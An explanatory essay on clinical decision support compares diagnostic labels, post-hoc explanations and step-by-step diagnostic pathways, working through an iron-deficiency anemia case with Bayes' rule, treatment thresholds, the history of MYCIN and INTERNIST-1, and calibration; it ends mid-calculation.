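# Explainable clinical decision support: diagnostic pathways, single labels and what explanations offer clinicians

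## How a diagnosis is reached and what software can return

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for a decision. Some systems warn of drug interactions or calculate risk scores. Others suggest a diagnosis, and most of these use a classifier, a model that takes a patient's data all at once and returns a single diagnostic category, called a label, usually with a probability and no intermediate steps. The data mostly come from electronic health records, which hold laboratory results, medications, notes and past diagnoses.

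Researchers disagree about whether software should return more than a diagnostic label. Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records*, want it to return a diagnostic pathway, the ordered sequence of tests and observations, with their results, that ends in a diagnosis. Other researchers would rely on tested accuracy without requiring reasons, and others would keep the label and attach an explanation to it. All of them assume a clinician who already has a way of reaching a diagnosis without software.

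### From a list of candidates to a decision

When a patient arrives with a complaint, the clinician considers the diseases that could explain it. The list of these diseases, ranked by likelihood, is the differential diagnosis. According to Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* (2026), clinicians usually form this list by pattern recognition, starting from the complaint and basic facts such as age and sex, and should ideally estimate a probability for each disease. The estimate before a given test is the pretest probability.

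The patient's history, the physical examination and then the tests all change these estimates. In Mandell's example, a patient has chest pain. The clinician learns of recent leg pain, finds a swollen, tender leg and raises the probability of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. A normal electrocardiogram and chest X-ray lower the probability of several other diagnoses. The next step is probably a CT scan of the lung's arteries, which changes the estimates again. At any point the clinician can order another test, start treatment or stop looking. The probabilities on the list need not add up to 100%, because a patient can have two diseases at once. For example, someone with chronic lung disease who becomes breathless may also have an embolism.

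Bayes' rule gives the size of each shift, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that she does not, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the frequency of that result among people with the disease divided by its frequency among people without it. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of disease unchanged. Mandell (2026), in *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results*, counts a ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a disease and one below 0.1 as strong evidence against it. Odds are converted back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

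The probability of disease after a test depends heavily on the probability before it. Mandell gives the example of a urine dipstick for urinary tract infection, which has a likelihood ratio of 4.73 when positive. If 30% of the women who take the test have an infection, a positive result raises the probability to 67%. If only 5% have one, a positive result raises it to 20%, so most positive results are false.

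### When to test and when to treat

The clinician still has to decide what to do with the probability. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, tied that choice to the benefits and harms of treatment. Take the simplest case, in which no further test is available. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, H the net harm of treating someone who does not, and p the probability of disease. Treatment is worth giving when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at

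treatment threshold = H / (B + H)

Mandell illustrates this with clot-dissolving drugs for a suspected heart attack. Suppose the drug kills 1% of the people who receive it by mistake, through bleeding in the brain, and cuts deaths by 3 percentage points among people who are having a heart attack. The threshold is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%, so a clinician who counts only deaths would treat any patient whose probability of a heart attack is above 25%. For an operation as drastic as removing a lung, the threshold might be above 95%.

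When a test is available, Pauker and Kassirer use two thresholds instead of one. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the clinician should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that the clinician should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two thresholds, where the result can change what the clinician does, and this range is narrower if the test carries risks.

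The formulas are simpler than practice, where pretest probabilities are often guesses, as Mandell stresses, and patients differ in how much risk they will accept. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the formula also assumes that the probability of disease and the consequences of treating it are independent. That assumption fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, as they do with recurrent blood clots. This problem largely doesn't apply to iron deficiency, because its reference standard is the absence of iron in the bone marrow.

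### A woman with anemia

A woman has a hemoglobin of 9.4 g/dL, a mean red-cell volume (MCV) of 72 fL and a ferritin of 8 µg/L. Hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. She is anemic because her level is below 12 g/dL, the World Health Organization's cut-off for women according to the review *Is It Time to Alter the Standard of Care for Iron Deficiency*. MCV is the average size of red cells, and hers are small, since laboratories usually set the lower limit of normal at about 80 fL. Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and its level in the blood reflects how much iron the body has stored.

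Suppose the blood count comes back first and shows low hemoglobin and a low MCV. Anemia with small red cells is often due to iron deficiency. In its guideline on laboratory testing, the University of Toronto (2024) lists two other possible causes, inherited hemoglobin disorders and anemia of chronic disease, and warns that a clinician who overlooks them may prescribe iron to someone who does not need it.

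A pretest probability and a likelihood ratio for ferritin are both available from Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (1992), in *Laboratory Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, who reviewed 55 studies that compared blood tests with examination of the bone marrow. Of 2,579 patients with a ferritin result, 809 were iron deficient, or 31%. Ferritin was below 15 µg/L in 474 of those 809 patients and in only 20 of the other 1,770, which gives a likelihood ratio of 51.85. For the woman:

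pretest odds = 809 / 1,770 = 0.457

posttest odds = 0.457 × 51.85 = 23.7

posttest probability = 23.7 / 24.7 = 96%

The 96% is probably a little high because it treats every ferritin below 15 alike. Guyatt and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 20 at a ferritin of 8 and puts her probability at about 90%. The underlying studies had weaknesses too. In 31 of 53, a single unblinded observer read the marrow samples, and results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. The 31% starting point may also be wrong, since a woman with heavy periods would start higher. With a result this low, the starting point matters less than it did for the dipstick. In Guyatt and colleagues' calculations for patients without inflammatory disease, a ferritin of 10 raises a pretest probability of 20% to 78%, and a pretest probability of 80% to 98%.

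Her MCV is also evidence. Values from 70 to 75 have a likelihood ratio of 3.33, which on its own would raise the probability from 31% to 60%. The MCV and ferritin ratios can be multiplied together only if the two results are independent, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Small cells and low ferritin can both result from the same shortage of iron, and when researchers put several tests into one statistical model, the others added little to ferritin. The ferritin ratio alone is therefore a safer guide than the 99% that multiplying by both would give.

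The ferritin test was worth ordering because it could have changed the treatment decision. If, for illustration, iron does four times as much good for a deficient patient as harm for one who is not deficient, the treatment threshold is 20%. The patient's probability of deficiency before the test was 31%, so the clinician would have treated her without it. A ferritin above 100, with a likelihood ratio of 0.08, would have cut the probability to about 4% and reversed that decision. Her actual result of 8 raised it to 90%, and more tests for iron deficiency would now add little. The most contrary result from any other test in the review, a low red-cell protoporphyrin with a ratio of 0.12, would lower the probability only to about 53%, still far above the threshold. The clinician can treat her and look for the cause of the deficiency, with bleeding a leading possibility.

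Many laboratories and guidelines replace all this with a cut-off, but they disagree on its value. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use 15 µg/L, while the American Gastroenterological Association uses 45 µg/L (I.M. Matters, *No ironclad values for iron deficiency*, 2025). The American Society of Hematology issued further guidelines in September 2026 (*ASH Sets New Standards for Diagnosing Iron Deficiency*, 2026), choosing 30 µg/L for most adults and 50 µg/L for women with heavy menstrual bleeding (James, *Millions More Americans Could Be Diagnosed With Iron Deficiency*, 2026). The woman's result of 8 µg/L is below all of these.

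A cut-off is easy to use but discards information. The gastroenterologists' cut-off of 45 has a sensitivity of 85% (the share of deficient patients below it) and a specificity of 92% (the share of other patients above it). A result below 45 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.08, or about 11, which would raise the woman's probability of deficiency from 31% to 83%. This is lower than 90% or 96% because the cut-off treats a ferritin of 8 the same as one of 44. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that reading continuous tests as yes or no also leads clinicians who follow Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds to test too little.

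### Guidelines as trees and as scores

Clinicians seldom do these calculations for each patient. For complex diagnoses they use guidelines, in which a panel of experts has set out the steps in advance.

Guidelines for anemia mostly take the form of a decision tree. Muyama, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis with Real-World Data*, drew up one with a specialist in internal medicine. It begins with hemoglobin and goes on to MCV if the patient is anemic. If the MCV is about 72, the next step is ferritin, while another branch leads from MCV to folate and vitamin B12. Each result selects the next test, so two patients with anemia may have quite different tests before diagnosis. If a required result is missing, the path can end in an "inconclusive diagnosis".

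Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet describe a different scheme, a points score, for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. To be scored, a patient must have antinuclear antibodies, which are antibodies against the contents of cell nuclei, at a titer of at least 1:80, meaning that the laboratory can still detect them after diluting the blood serum eightyfold. The remaining findings are grouped into categories, and each is worth a set number of points, but only the highest-scoring finding in a category counts. For example, delirium is worth 2 points and a seizure 5, and both are neuropsychiatric, so a patient with both scores 5. A patient with 10 or more points is diagnosed with lupus.

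The tree sets the order of all the tests, whereas the score sets only the entry test, after which a clinician can look for points in any order and stop at ten. Neither shows a probability. The experts' view of what is likely, and of how sure one needs to be, is already built into the branch points and the weights.

### What software could return for this woman

Suppose a hospital runs diagnostic software on her record, and take the outputs below as illustrations.

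A classifier might return "iron-deficiency anemia, 0.94". The clinician can compare that number with a treatment threshold, much like the posttest probability above. The classifier processes all its inputs at once, so it does not give separate probabilities for before and after the ferritin result.

Software could also return the same label with an explanation. A typical explanation ranks the inputs by how much they contributed to the label, with ferritin of 8 first, MCV of 72 second and hemoglobin third. This ranking does not depend on the order in which anyone measured the values. The explanation is post-hoc if a separate method produces it after the classifier has produced its output.

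Software can also return a pathway that shows the steps to a diagnosis. For example, a low hemoglobin of 9.4, an MCV of 72, which indicates small red cells, and a low ferritin of 8 lead to a diagnosis of iron-deficiency anemia. Such software can start before the laboratory has measured ferritin, in which case it recommends measuring it. This is sequential diagnosis, in which each result determines the next question or test. The steps may come from a written guideline, or the software may learn them from the records of earlier patients.

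The categories overlap a little. Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet point out that a decision tree trained on patient data is a classifier, but the branches that lead to its label are also a pathway. Random forests, which combine the votes of many such trees, return only the label.

### Two meanings of "explain"

A clinician who asks for an explanation of the woman's diagnosis may want to know why the model returned this label, which depends on its inputs and calculation. The clinician may instead want to know why the diagnosis is right, which depends on physiology and evidence about the tests, whether or not software was used. Iron depletion is the only significant cause of low ferritin in the blood, according to the review *Iron homeostasis in older adults*, and ferritin falls before the red cells change shape or the patient becomes anemic. Low ferritin, small red cells and anemia together therefore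 fit an iron shortage that has gone on for some time.

The answers can differ. A classifier whose training records include many patients already taking iron tablets might label this woman correctly because her file contains a prescription for iron. The prescription would then explain the model's output, but the diagnosis is right because her iron stores are empty.

Conversely, an explanation can be accurate when the label is wrong. A classifier might label a patient with rheumatoid arthritis "not iron deficient" because their ferritin of 50 is above the threshold it learned. That may accurately describe the calculation, but the label may still be wrong because inflammation raises ferritin. According to Guyatt and colleagues' figures, if the pretest probability of iron deficiency is 40%, a ferritin of 50 lowers it to 38% in a patient without inflammatory disease but raises it to 53% in a patient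 with one.

A label alone doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right or how the model reached it. A post-hoc explanation is meant to show how the model reached it. A pathway lists tests and results that a clinician can check against medical knowledge, which helps in judging whether the diagnosis is right, but it shows how the model reached the diagnosis only if the software actually used those steps.

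## Why some want a diagnosis to come with its steps

For the woman with anemia, a good classifier and a good pathway both reach the diagnosis "iron-deficiency anemia". People who want the pathway think clinicians need the most help before they reach the diagnosis. In a 2021 opinion article in *JAMA*, Adler-Milstein, Chen and Dhaliwal argue that developers of diagnostic AI have focused for too long on predicting the final label. They want software for "wayfinding", which they define as interpreting the context of a case and giving cues that guide the clinician.

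Adler-Milstein and her co-authors describe diagnosis as a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it and plans a next step, which produces new information. According to *Next-generation AI should shift from diagnostic predicting to “wayfinding”*, a summary by ACDIS, an association of hospital documentation specialists, they accept that current tools work well for narrow, well-defined questions but say the tools don't help with "what should be done next". They also predict that label-only tools "are unlikely to garner the trust of clinicians".

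Adler-Milstein, in *The Future of AI for Diagnosis*, uses the comparison with navigation to explain that software should help clinicians see where they are in the diagnostic process and choose the paths most likely to reduce uncertainty, while they still analyze the data and make the decisions. *A Stepwise Approach to Diagnostic Excellence*, by Halamka and Cerrato, quotes an example from the *JAMA* article in which software detects a change in sleep or walking distance in data from a patient's wearable device. Without having to make a diagnosis, the software suggests asking about sleep apnea or comparing the blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, which is a test for narrowed leg arteries.

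Muyama and colleagues want software that makes a diagnosis, but they think clinicians will adopt it only if it presents the diagnosis as a pathway that follows the steps of medical reasoning. They start from the limits of guidelines, which expert panels write for the majority of patients. The advice can therefore fail older people and people with several diseases. Panels also take years to update guidelines and cannot write one for every disease. Software that learned pathways from patient records might fill some of these gaps.

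### What the steps would add

The most distinctive benefit of a pathway system is that it can help before the diagnosis is known. Suppose the woman's blood count is back but nobody has measured her ferritin. A pathway system can recommend the test, whereas the classifiers that Muyama and colleagues used for comparison would need someone to order it or let the software estimate the result. Once the result of 8 is back, software can add little. But an instruction to "order ferritin" is as opaque as a label if it comes without a reason. To judge the advice, the clinician also needs to see what the result would change.

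A clinician can also check each step. For a patient with rheumatoid arthritis and a ferritin of 50, a pathway might go straight from the ferritin to "anemia of chronic disease". The clinician can object that this step ignores the effect of inflammation on ferritin, and look for other evidence. If she saw only a label with a probability of 0.7, she would have no particular step to dispute. Muyama and colleagues argue that the sequence of tests and values lets a reader understand a diagnosis in much the way clinicians reason. They base this on what the pathways look like, as their experiments measured accuracy and pathway length on synthetic records, not whether clinicians understood the diagnoses.

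When the diagnosis is wrong, the steps can show where it went wrong. Muyama and colleagues' model sometimes went from positive antinuclear antibodies to a positive test for anti-dsDNA, an antibody against the body's own DNA, and then straight to lupus. Those findings do not add up to the ten points that the lupus score requires, so anyone who knows the score can see that the model stopped too early. Steps that the model left out are harder to notice. The same model missed 130 patients with lupus, mostly because it stopped before checking findings that would have taken them past ten points. The most common pathway among them left nine findings unchecked, but it had fifteen steps and would look thorough to a clinician.

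The last claimed benefit is fewer needless tests. On the anemia tree, for example, the woman doesn't need vitamin B12 and folate tests because her red cells are small. But cutting tests can reduce accuracy. When Muyama and colleagues chose a lupus model that balanced accuracy against the burden of testing, its pathways averaged about 10 steps instead of 14, and accuracy fell by two percentage points. Testing one item at a time can also take longer than running several tests on one blood sample.

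### MYCIN and its two commands

The demand for visible steps goes back to the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that suggested which bacteria were causing a severe infection and which antibiotics to give. It asked the doctor about the patient and applied several hundred if-then rules that the team had collected from experts.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example of how a doctor could use those questions. MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor can type WHY. The program displays its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and lists what it has established so far: the bacteria are Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, these findings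 and an infection that began outside hospital are together strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, the program shows that the category is needed to identify the organism.

The HOW command works in the other direction. If a doctor types HOW about the oxygen finding, the system shows the rule that produced it, with a weight of 0.8 for that finding and 0.2 for the alternative. If she types it about the Gram stain, the system shows that she entered that result herself in answer to question 11.

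MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, and could translate the rules into English. The rule on the doctor's screen was therefore the one the program was using. A post-hoc explanation of a classifier is not guaranteed to reflect how the classifier reached its output.

The feature began as a tool for programmers. According to the team's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in computer code, to help with debugging. His colleagues realized that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. A 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at MIT, then greatly influenced them. Gorry's group had a program that gave good advice on acute kidney failure, but he thought experts also had to see the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that they could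 correct them. Muyama and colleagues make much the same argument about checking steps and finding errors.

MYCIN's team acknowledged a serious gap in its explanations. The rule about Enterobacteriaceae, for example, does not state why it matters where the patient caught the infection. The history calls this missing information "support knowledge", the mechanisms or associations that make a rule true, and considers the gap most serious for students, who may not already know the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that making this knowledge explicit would make such systems easier to understand and modify. MYCIN could therefore explain how it had reached a conclusion much better than why the conclusion was medically right. A pathway of test results can have the same gap. "Ferritin 8, therefore iron deficiency" is much more useful to a doctor who knows that ferritin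 reflects iron stores than to someone who does not.

### What physicians asked for in 1981

The MYCIN researchers suspected that doctors would reject advice without reasons, and later tested this with a survey. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) report how 146 physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

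| Demand on the system | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

In Teach and Shortliffe's survey of physicians, the ability to explain decisions ranked first among 15 capabilities of a computer consultation system. They conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate.

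The ratings do not quite support that. The physicians were judging whether a system must never be wrong, and most doctors know that no consultant meets that standard. They were not asked, in any of the 15 demands, to choose between a more accurate system and one that explains itself better, so a physician could rate explanation highly and still prefer the more accurate system. The sample also leaned toward physicians interested in medical computing. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on the subject, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied from a group of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Still, the demands varied little between types of physician, and their order did not change after the course.

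### The "Greek Oracle"

Miller and Masarie, who had built a diagnostic program themselves, had a different complaint. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they used the term "Greek Oracle" for a program that takes in a whole case and returns an answer. They believed this ambitious model was one reason so few doctors had accepted diagnostic expert systems, programs that, like MYCIN, apply knowledge people have written down.

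INTERNIST-1 was a University of Pittsburgh program for diagnosis across internal medicine. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) recalls that a clinician typically spent 60 to 90 minutes on one case, translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 terms, typing them in and watching the program work through the case. Yet he observes that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult.

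The team therefore turned the same knowledge base into a toolkit, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which could answer a narrower question in seconds or minutes. For example, a doctor could enter a patient's findings and a suspected diagnosis. The program listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the unchecked findings worth checking next. A doctor who suspected iron deficiency from a blood count might have found ferritin among the unchecked ones.

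This idea is close to wayfinding and predates the *JAMA* article by three decades. But it is about who runs the consultation, and it only partly supports the demand for visible reasoning. A program can display every rule and still take over the case. MYCIN explained its questions, but it also decided what to ask, and the doctor had to type in the answers.

### Why the rules faded

MYCIN never went into routine use, mainly for practical reasons. It ran on a large shared computer with no connection to patients' records, so a doctor had to enter everything by hand.

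The knowledge also took a long time to write. Miller reports that a contributor needed two to four weeks of full-time work to review the literature on a single disease, and that the INTERNIST-1 and QMR knowledge base has taken about 50 person-years. Even so, it could not represent how an illness unfolds. Appendicitis and Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might differ in the program's input only by the word "acute" or "chronic" before "abdominal pain". Harry Pople, the project's computer scientist, designed richer structures to deal with this. Jack Myers, the senior physician, had already put in a decade of work and remarked that he did not have another person-century left in him. Rules about treatment, which MYCIN also needed, are even harder to maintain. Miller estimates that the known findings of a disease change by 1% to 3% a year, while views on the best therapy go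 out of date within a few years.

Machine learning avoids much of this labor. *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* distinguishes expert systems, which apply rules that imitate an ideal physician, from machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from past data. The newer systems often match or exceed physicians' accuracy, but people often cannot follow how they work. The visible steps therefore disappeared with the handwritten rules, and this seems to have had more to do with cost and convenience than with whether doctors found the steps useful.

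Clinicians still use some expert systems. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* tested one and found that language models had quickly reached a similar level of diagnostic performance. The expert system's knowledge base contained the correct diagnosis for all 36 test cases, but its top 25 suggestions omitted that diagnosis in 9 of them. Some of those patients had a rare disease with common symptoms such as fever, and the program favors common diseases when the evidence for each disease is weak.

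### What clinicians ask for now

More recent evidence suggests that clinicians want help deciding what to do more than an explanation of the model. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared more about how to use and act on a system's output within their existing work than about technical transparency. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. What clinicians needed to know also depended on their role and setting, and some learned what a system was good for by experimenting with it.

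This fits wayfinding well, since "measure ferritin next" is guidance a clinician can act on, but it fits less well with the idea that clinicians want to inspect a model's reasoning. The clinicians also valued insights that were new to them and suited the context. A pathway that retraces the standard anemia guideline would give an experienced doctor nothing new, so the benefit may be greatest in the unusual cases that Muyama and colleagues have in mind. Sixteen interviews in one country can show what kinds of needs exist, but not how common they are.

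Larger surveys tend to ask about control. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of respondents to a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This is compatible with Adler-Milstein's view that the clinician still decides, but it doesn't favor pathways in particular, because a doctor can also overrule a single label.

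### The expert who sees it at once

One objection is that experts often do not reason in steps. A hematologist who reads the woman's results probably recognizes iron deficiency immediately, and goes through the sequence from hemoglobin to MCV to ferritin only when a student asks or when writing notes. If so, software that prints the sequence imitates how doctors justify a diagnosis rather than how they reach it, and it is doubtful that its pathways resemble clinicians' reasoning.

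The history of INTERNIST-1 gives the objection some support. Pople studied Myers's logic by having him think aloud while solving difficult cases. The team's first program reasoned from the causes of disease that Myers had described. It became impossibly slow as the number of findings grew, and the team abandoned it after a year. At Myers's suggestion, they switched to a more empirical method that scored how strongly each finding pointed to each disease. An expert's knowledge of causes did not directly yield a good diagnostic procedure, although the immediate obstacle was computing time.

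Psychologists often describe diagnosis as a mixture of fast recognition (System 1) and slow, deliberate analysis (System 2). *System 2 Diagnostic Process for the Next Generation of Physicians* stresses that the slow process lets inexperienced physicians reach accurate, reproducible diagnoses without a specialist's tacit knowledge. On this view, steps are useful because many clinicians, and most clinicians faced with an unfamiliar disease, have no pattern to recognize. Even the hematologist needs steps at times. She may suspect iron deficiency as soon as she sees the blood count, but she still has to decide whether to measure ferritin.

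Scott and colleagues had already given a more general reply in 1977, writing that a consultation program "need not be a psychological model". It has to reach similar answers to an expert's using the same or similar knowledge, and its explanation has to show how it used that knowledge. Physicians seem to have agreed, since Teach and Shortliffe's respondents rated explaining decisions at 1.42 and simulating physicians' thinking at 0.64. Similarly, readers can check a mathematical proof whether or not the mathematician found the result in that order.

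The reply defends the claim that clinicians can check the steps, but not the claim that the steps resemble the way clinicians think.

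## Why others put tested accuracy before reasons

A clinician can check a pathway only as well as she knows the medicine behind it, and plausible steps can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. Some researchers therefore prefer to test the software on many patients whose diagnosis doctors already know, count how often it is right, and let clinicians use a label without an explanation if the results are good enough. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a system's output if the system has passed the kind of testing that medicine requires of drugs and devices.

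Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They name the ethicist Alex John London, who argued for accuracy in a 2019 essay, as the figurehead of that side.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

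London thinks people who demand explanations take their idea of an expert from fields such as structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge needs a certain beam because they understand loads and materials well enough to calculate what will happen. Medicine often lacks that kind of knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for half a century without being sure why it stabilizes mood. In both cases, they relied on experience that patients benefited.

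Reasons can also be convincing and wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. The reasoning behind either treatment would probably have satisfied a doctor who asked for it.

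London adds that clinicians' own judgment is often opaque. When a doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient unlike those in the trials, it may be unclear what she is basing the change on, or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. Researchers can at least measure a program's error rate and reduce it. If an opaque program misses fewer cancers than a simple one, a hospital that insists on the simple one will miss some cancers the opaque one would have caught.

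Blackman and Veerapen support this view by pointing out that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model of any kind. But a hospital can choose only from models that exist, and the best explainable one may be just as good as the others.

London's conclusion applies where medicine does not understand the causes well. Doctors know why ferritin is low when iron stores are empty, so they have little reason to give up explanations for the woman with anemia. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) also object to the comparison with drugs. They point out that medicine expects users to understand some tools better than others, and that only specialists may operate radiography machines because these can fail in ways the user has to control.

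Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, restate the case that people can trust things they don't understand. People trust acetaminophen, whose mechanism is still not fully clear, because of the trials behind it and the agencies that approve drugs. Understanding something doesn't guarantee trust either. The three authors imagine a simple, fully transparent program that ranks patients for organ transplants fairly, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Reading its rules would make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues require a model to be accurate and also to distribute its expected benefits and harms in a way that people can defend ethically. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), a policy paper on Singapore, similarly suggests that regulators could judge unexplainable tools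 by whether their use is justifiable.

### Why an explanation may not justify one diagnosis

Writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of the explanations themselves, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They accept that post-hoc explanations can help developers find faults in a model across many cases, but they object to using an explanation to decide whether a particular output is right.

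Holm describes two problems that critics raise. The first is what Ghassemi and her co-authors call the interpretability gap. An explanation might highlight a region of a scan, but it does not show what about that region affected the output. The clinician has to fill in the rest, and she is likely to assume that the model responded to whatever she finds important. The second problem applies to post-hoc explanations in general. The reasons they give may not be the ones that led to the label.

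Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap mostly affects images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own, while an entry in a health record has a clear meaning. This is a fair point, but clear inputs only narrow the gap. If an explanation ranks ferritin first for the patient with rheumatoid arthritis and a ferritin of 50, the doctor understands the value but still cannot tell whether the classifier allowed for the effect of inflammation.

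Ghassemi and her co-authors would put the effort into validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible". They also want evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that the system does not disadvantage marginalized groups. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a statistics blog post, quotes their comparison with acetaminophen, which doctors know from randomized trials to be safe and effective even though there are competing explanations of how it works. In a 2020 talk, summarized in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs.

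Their criticism was of the methods available in 2021, so better methods could resolve it. That does not seem to have happened yet in cancer imaging. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still finds explanations unstable, often unfaithful to the model's logic and insufficiently validated in clinical use.

### Tasks with no steps to show

A bare label is most suitable when the software reads a single image or recording. A program that looks for diabetic eye disease in a photograph of the retina has all its evidence in the photograph and no next test to choose. Some programs also detect things that doctors cannot see. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, mention a model that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can come and go, in electrocardiograms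 recorded while the heart is beating normally. A cardiologist would see a normal rhythm on the same recording, so the software has no familiar diagnostic steps to display.

Even defenders of explanations accept some exceptions. Cinà and colleagues think that software for reconstructing images faster might not need explanations, but that a tool for predicting complications might need them if doctor and patient will discuss the risk. Holm accepts that tested accuracy can be enough for some decisions, but argues that it is not enough when an opaque system recommends removing both breasts as the best treatment for cancer, because the patient needs to know why that option ranks above the others.

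The woman's anemia is somewhere in between. A validated label would help her once her ferritin result is back, but not while the clinician is still deciding which tests to order. Researchers could also validate software that recommends tests, by checking whether patients reach the right diagnosis with fewer tests. Someone who puts tested accuracy first can therefore accept a pathway without requiring reasons for each step.

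### What has to replace the explanation

London would approve a system only for the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases. For example, a well-known pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Critics treat this as a reason to prefer models that people can inspect. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care. It would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs intensive care, because that is a different task.

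The next requirement is external validation, a test on patients from a different place, period or setting than those in the training data. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited from 2015 to 2019, 434 of whom had malignant tumors, and its AUROC was 0.91. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

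A good result in one place may not hold in another. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Many models never get a proper test. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 606 models for predicting the course of Covid-19, of which 545 were at high risk of bias, so their reported accuracy was probably too high.

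### Calibration

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A clinician who wants to compare a predicted probability with a treatment threshold also needs the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% probability of disease have it.

Suppose a hospital tests two classifiers for iron deficiency on 1,000 patients, and both sort the patients into the same three groups:

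| Patients | Actually iron deficient | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 (5%) | 5% | 2% |
| 300 | 90 (30%) | 30% | 12% |
| 100 | 90 (90%) | 90% | 60% |

The classifiers rank the patients identically, so both have an AUROC of 0.84, but only A is calibrated. B's probabilities imply 108 deficient patients, when there are 210.

Now apply the 20% treatment threshold from the earlier example, in which iron does four times as much good for a deficient patient as harm for anyone else. Clinicians who follow A treat the 400 patients in the lower two rows, including 180 who are deficient. Clinicians who follow B treat only the last 100 and reach 90 of them. If each correct treatment counts as 4 and each unnecessary one as −1, the totals are:

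A: 180 × 4 − 220 = 500

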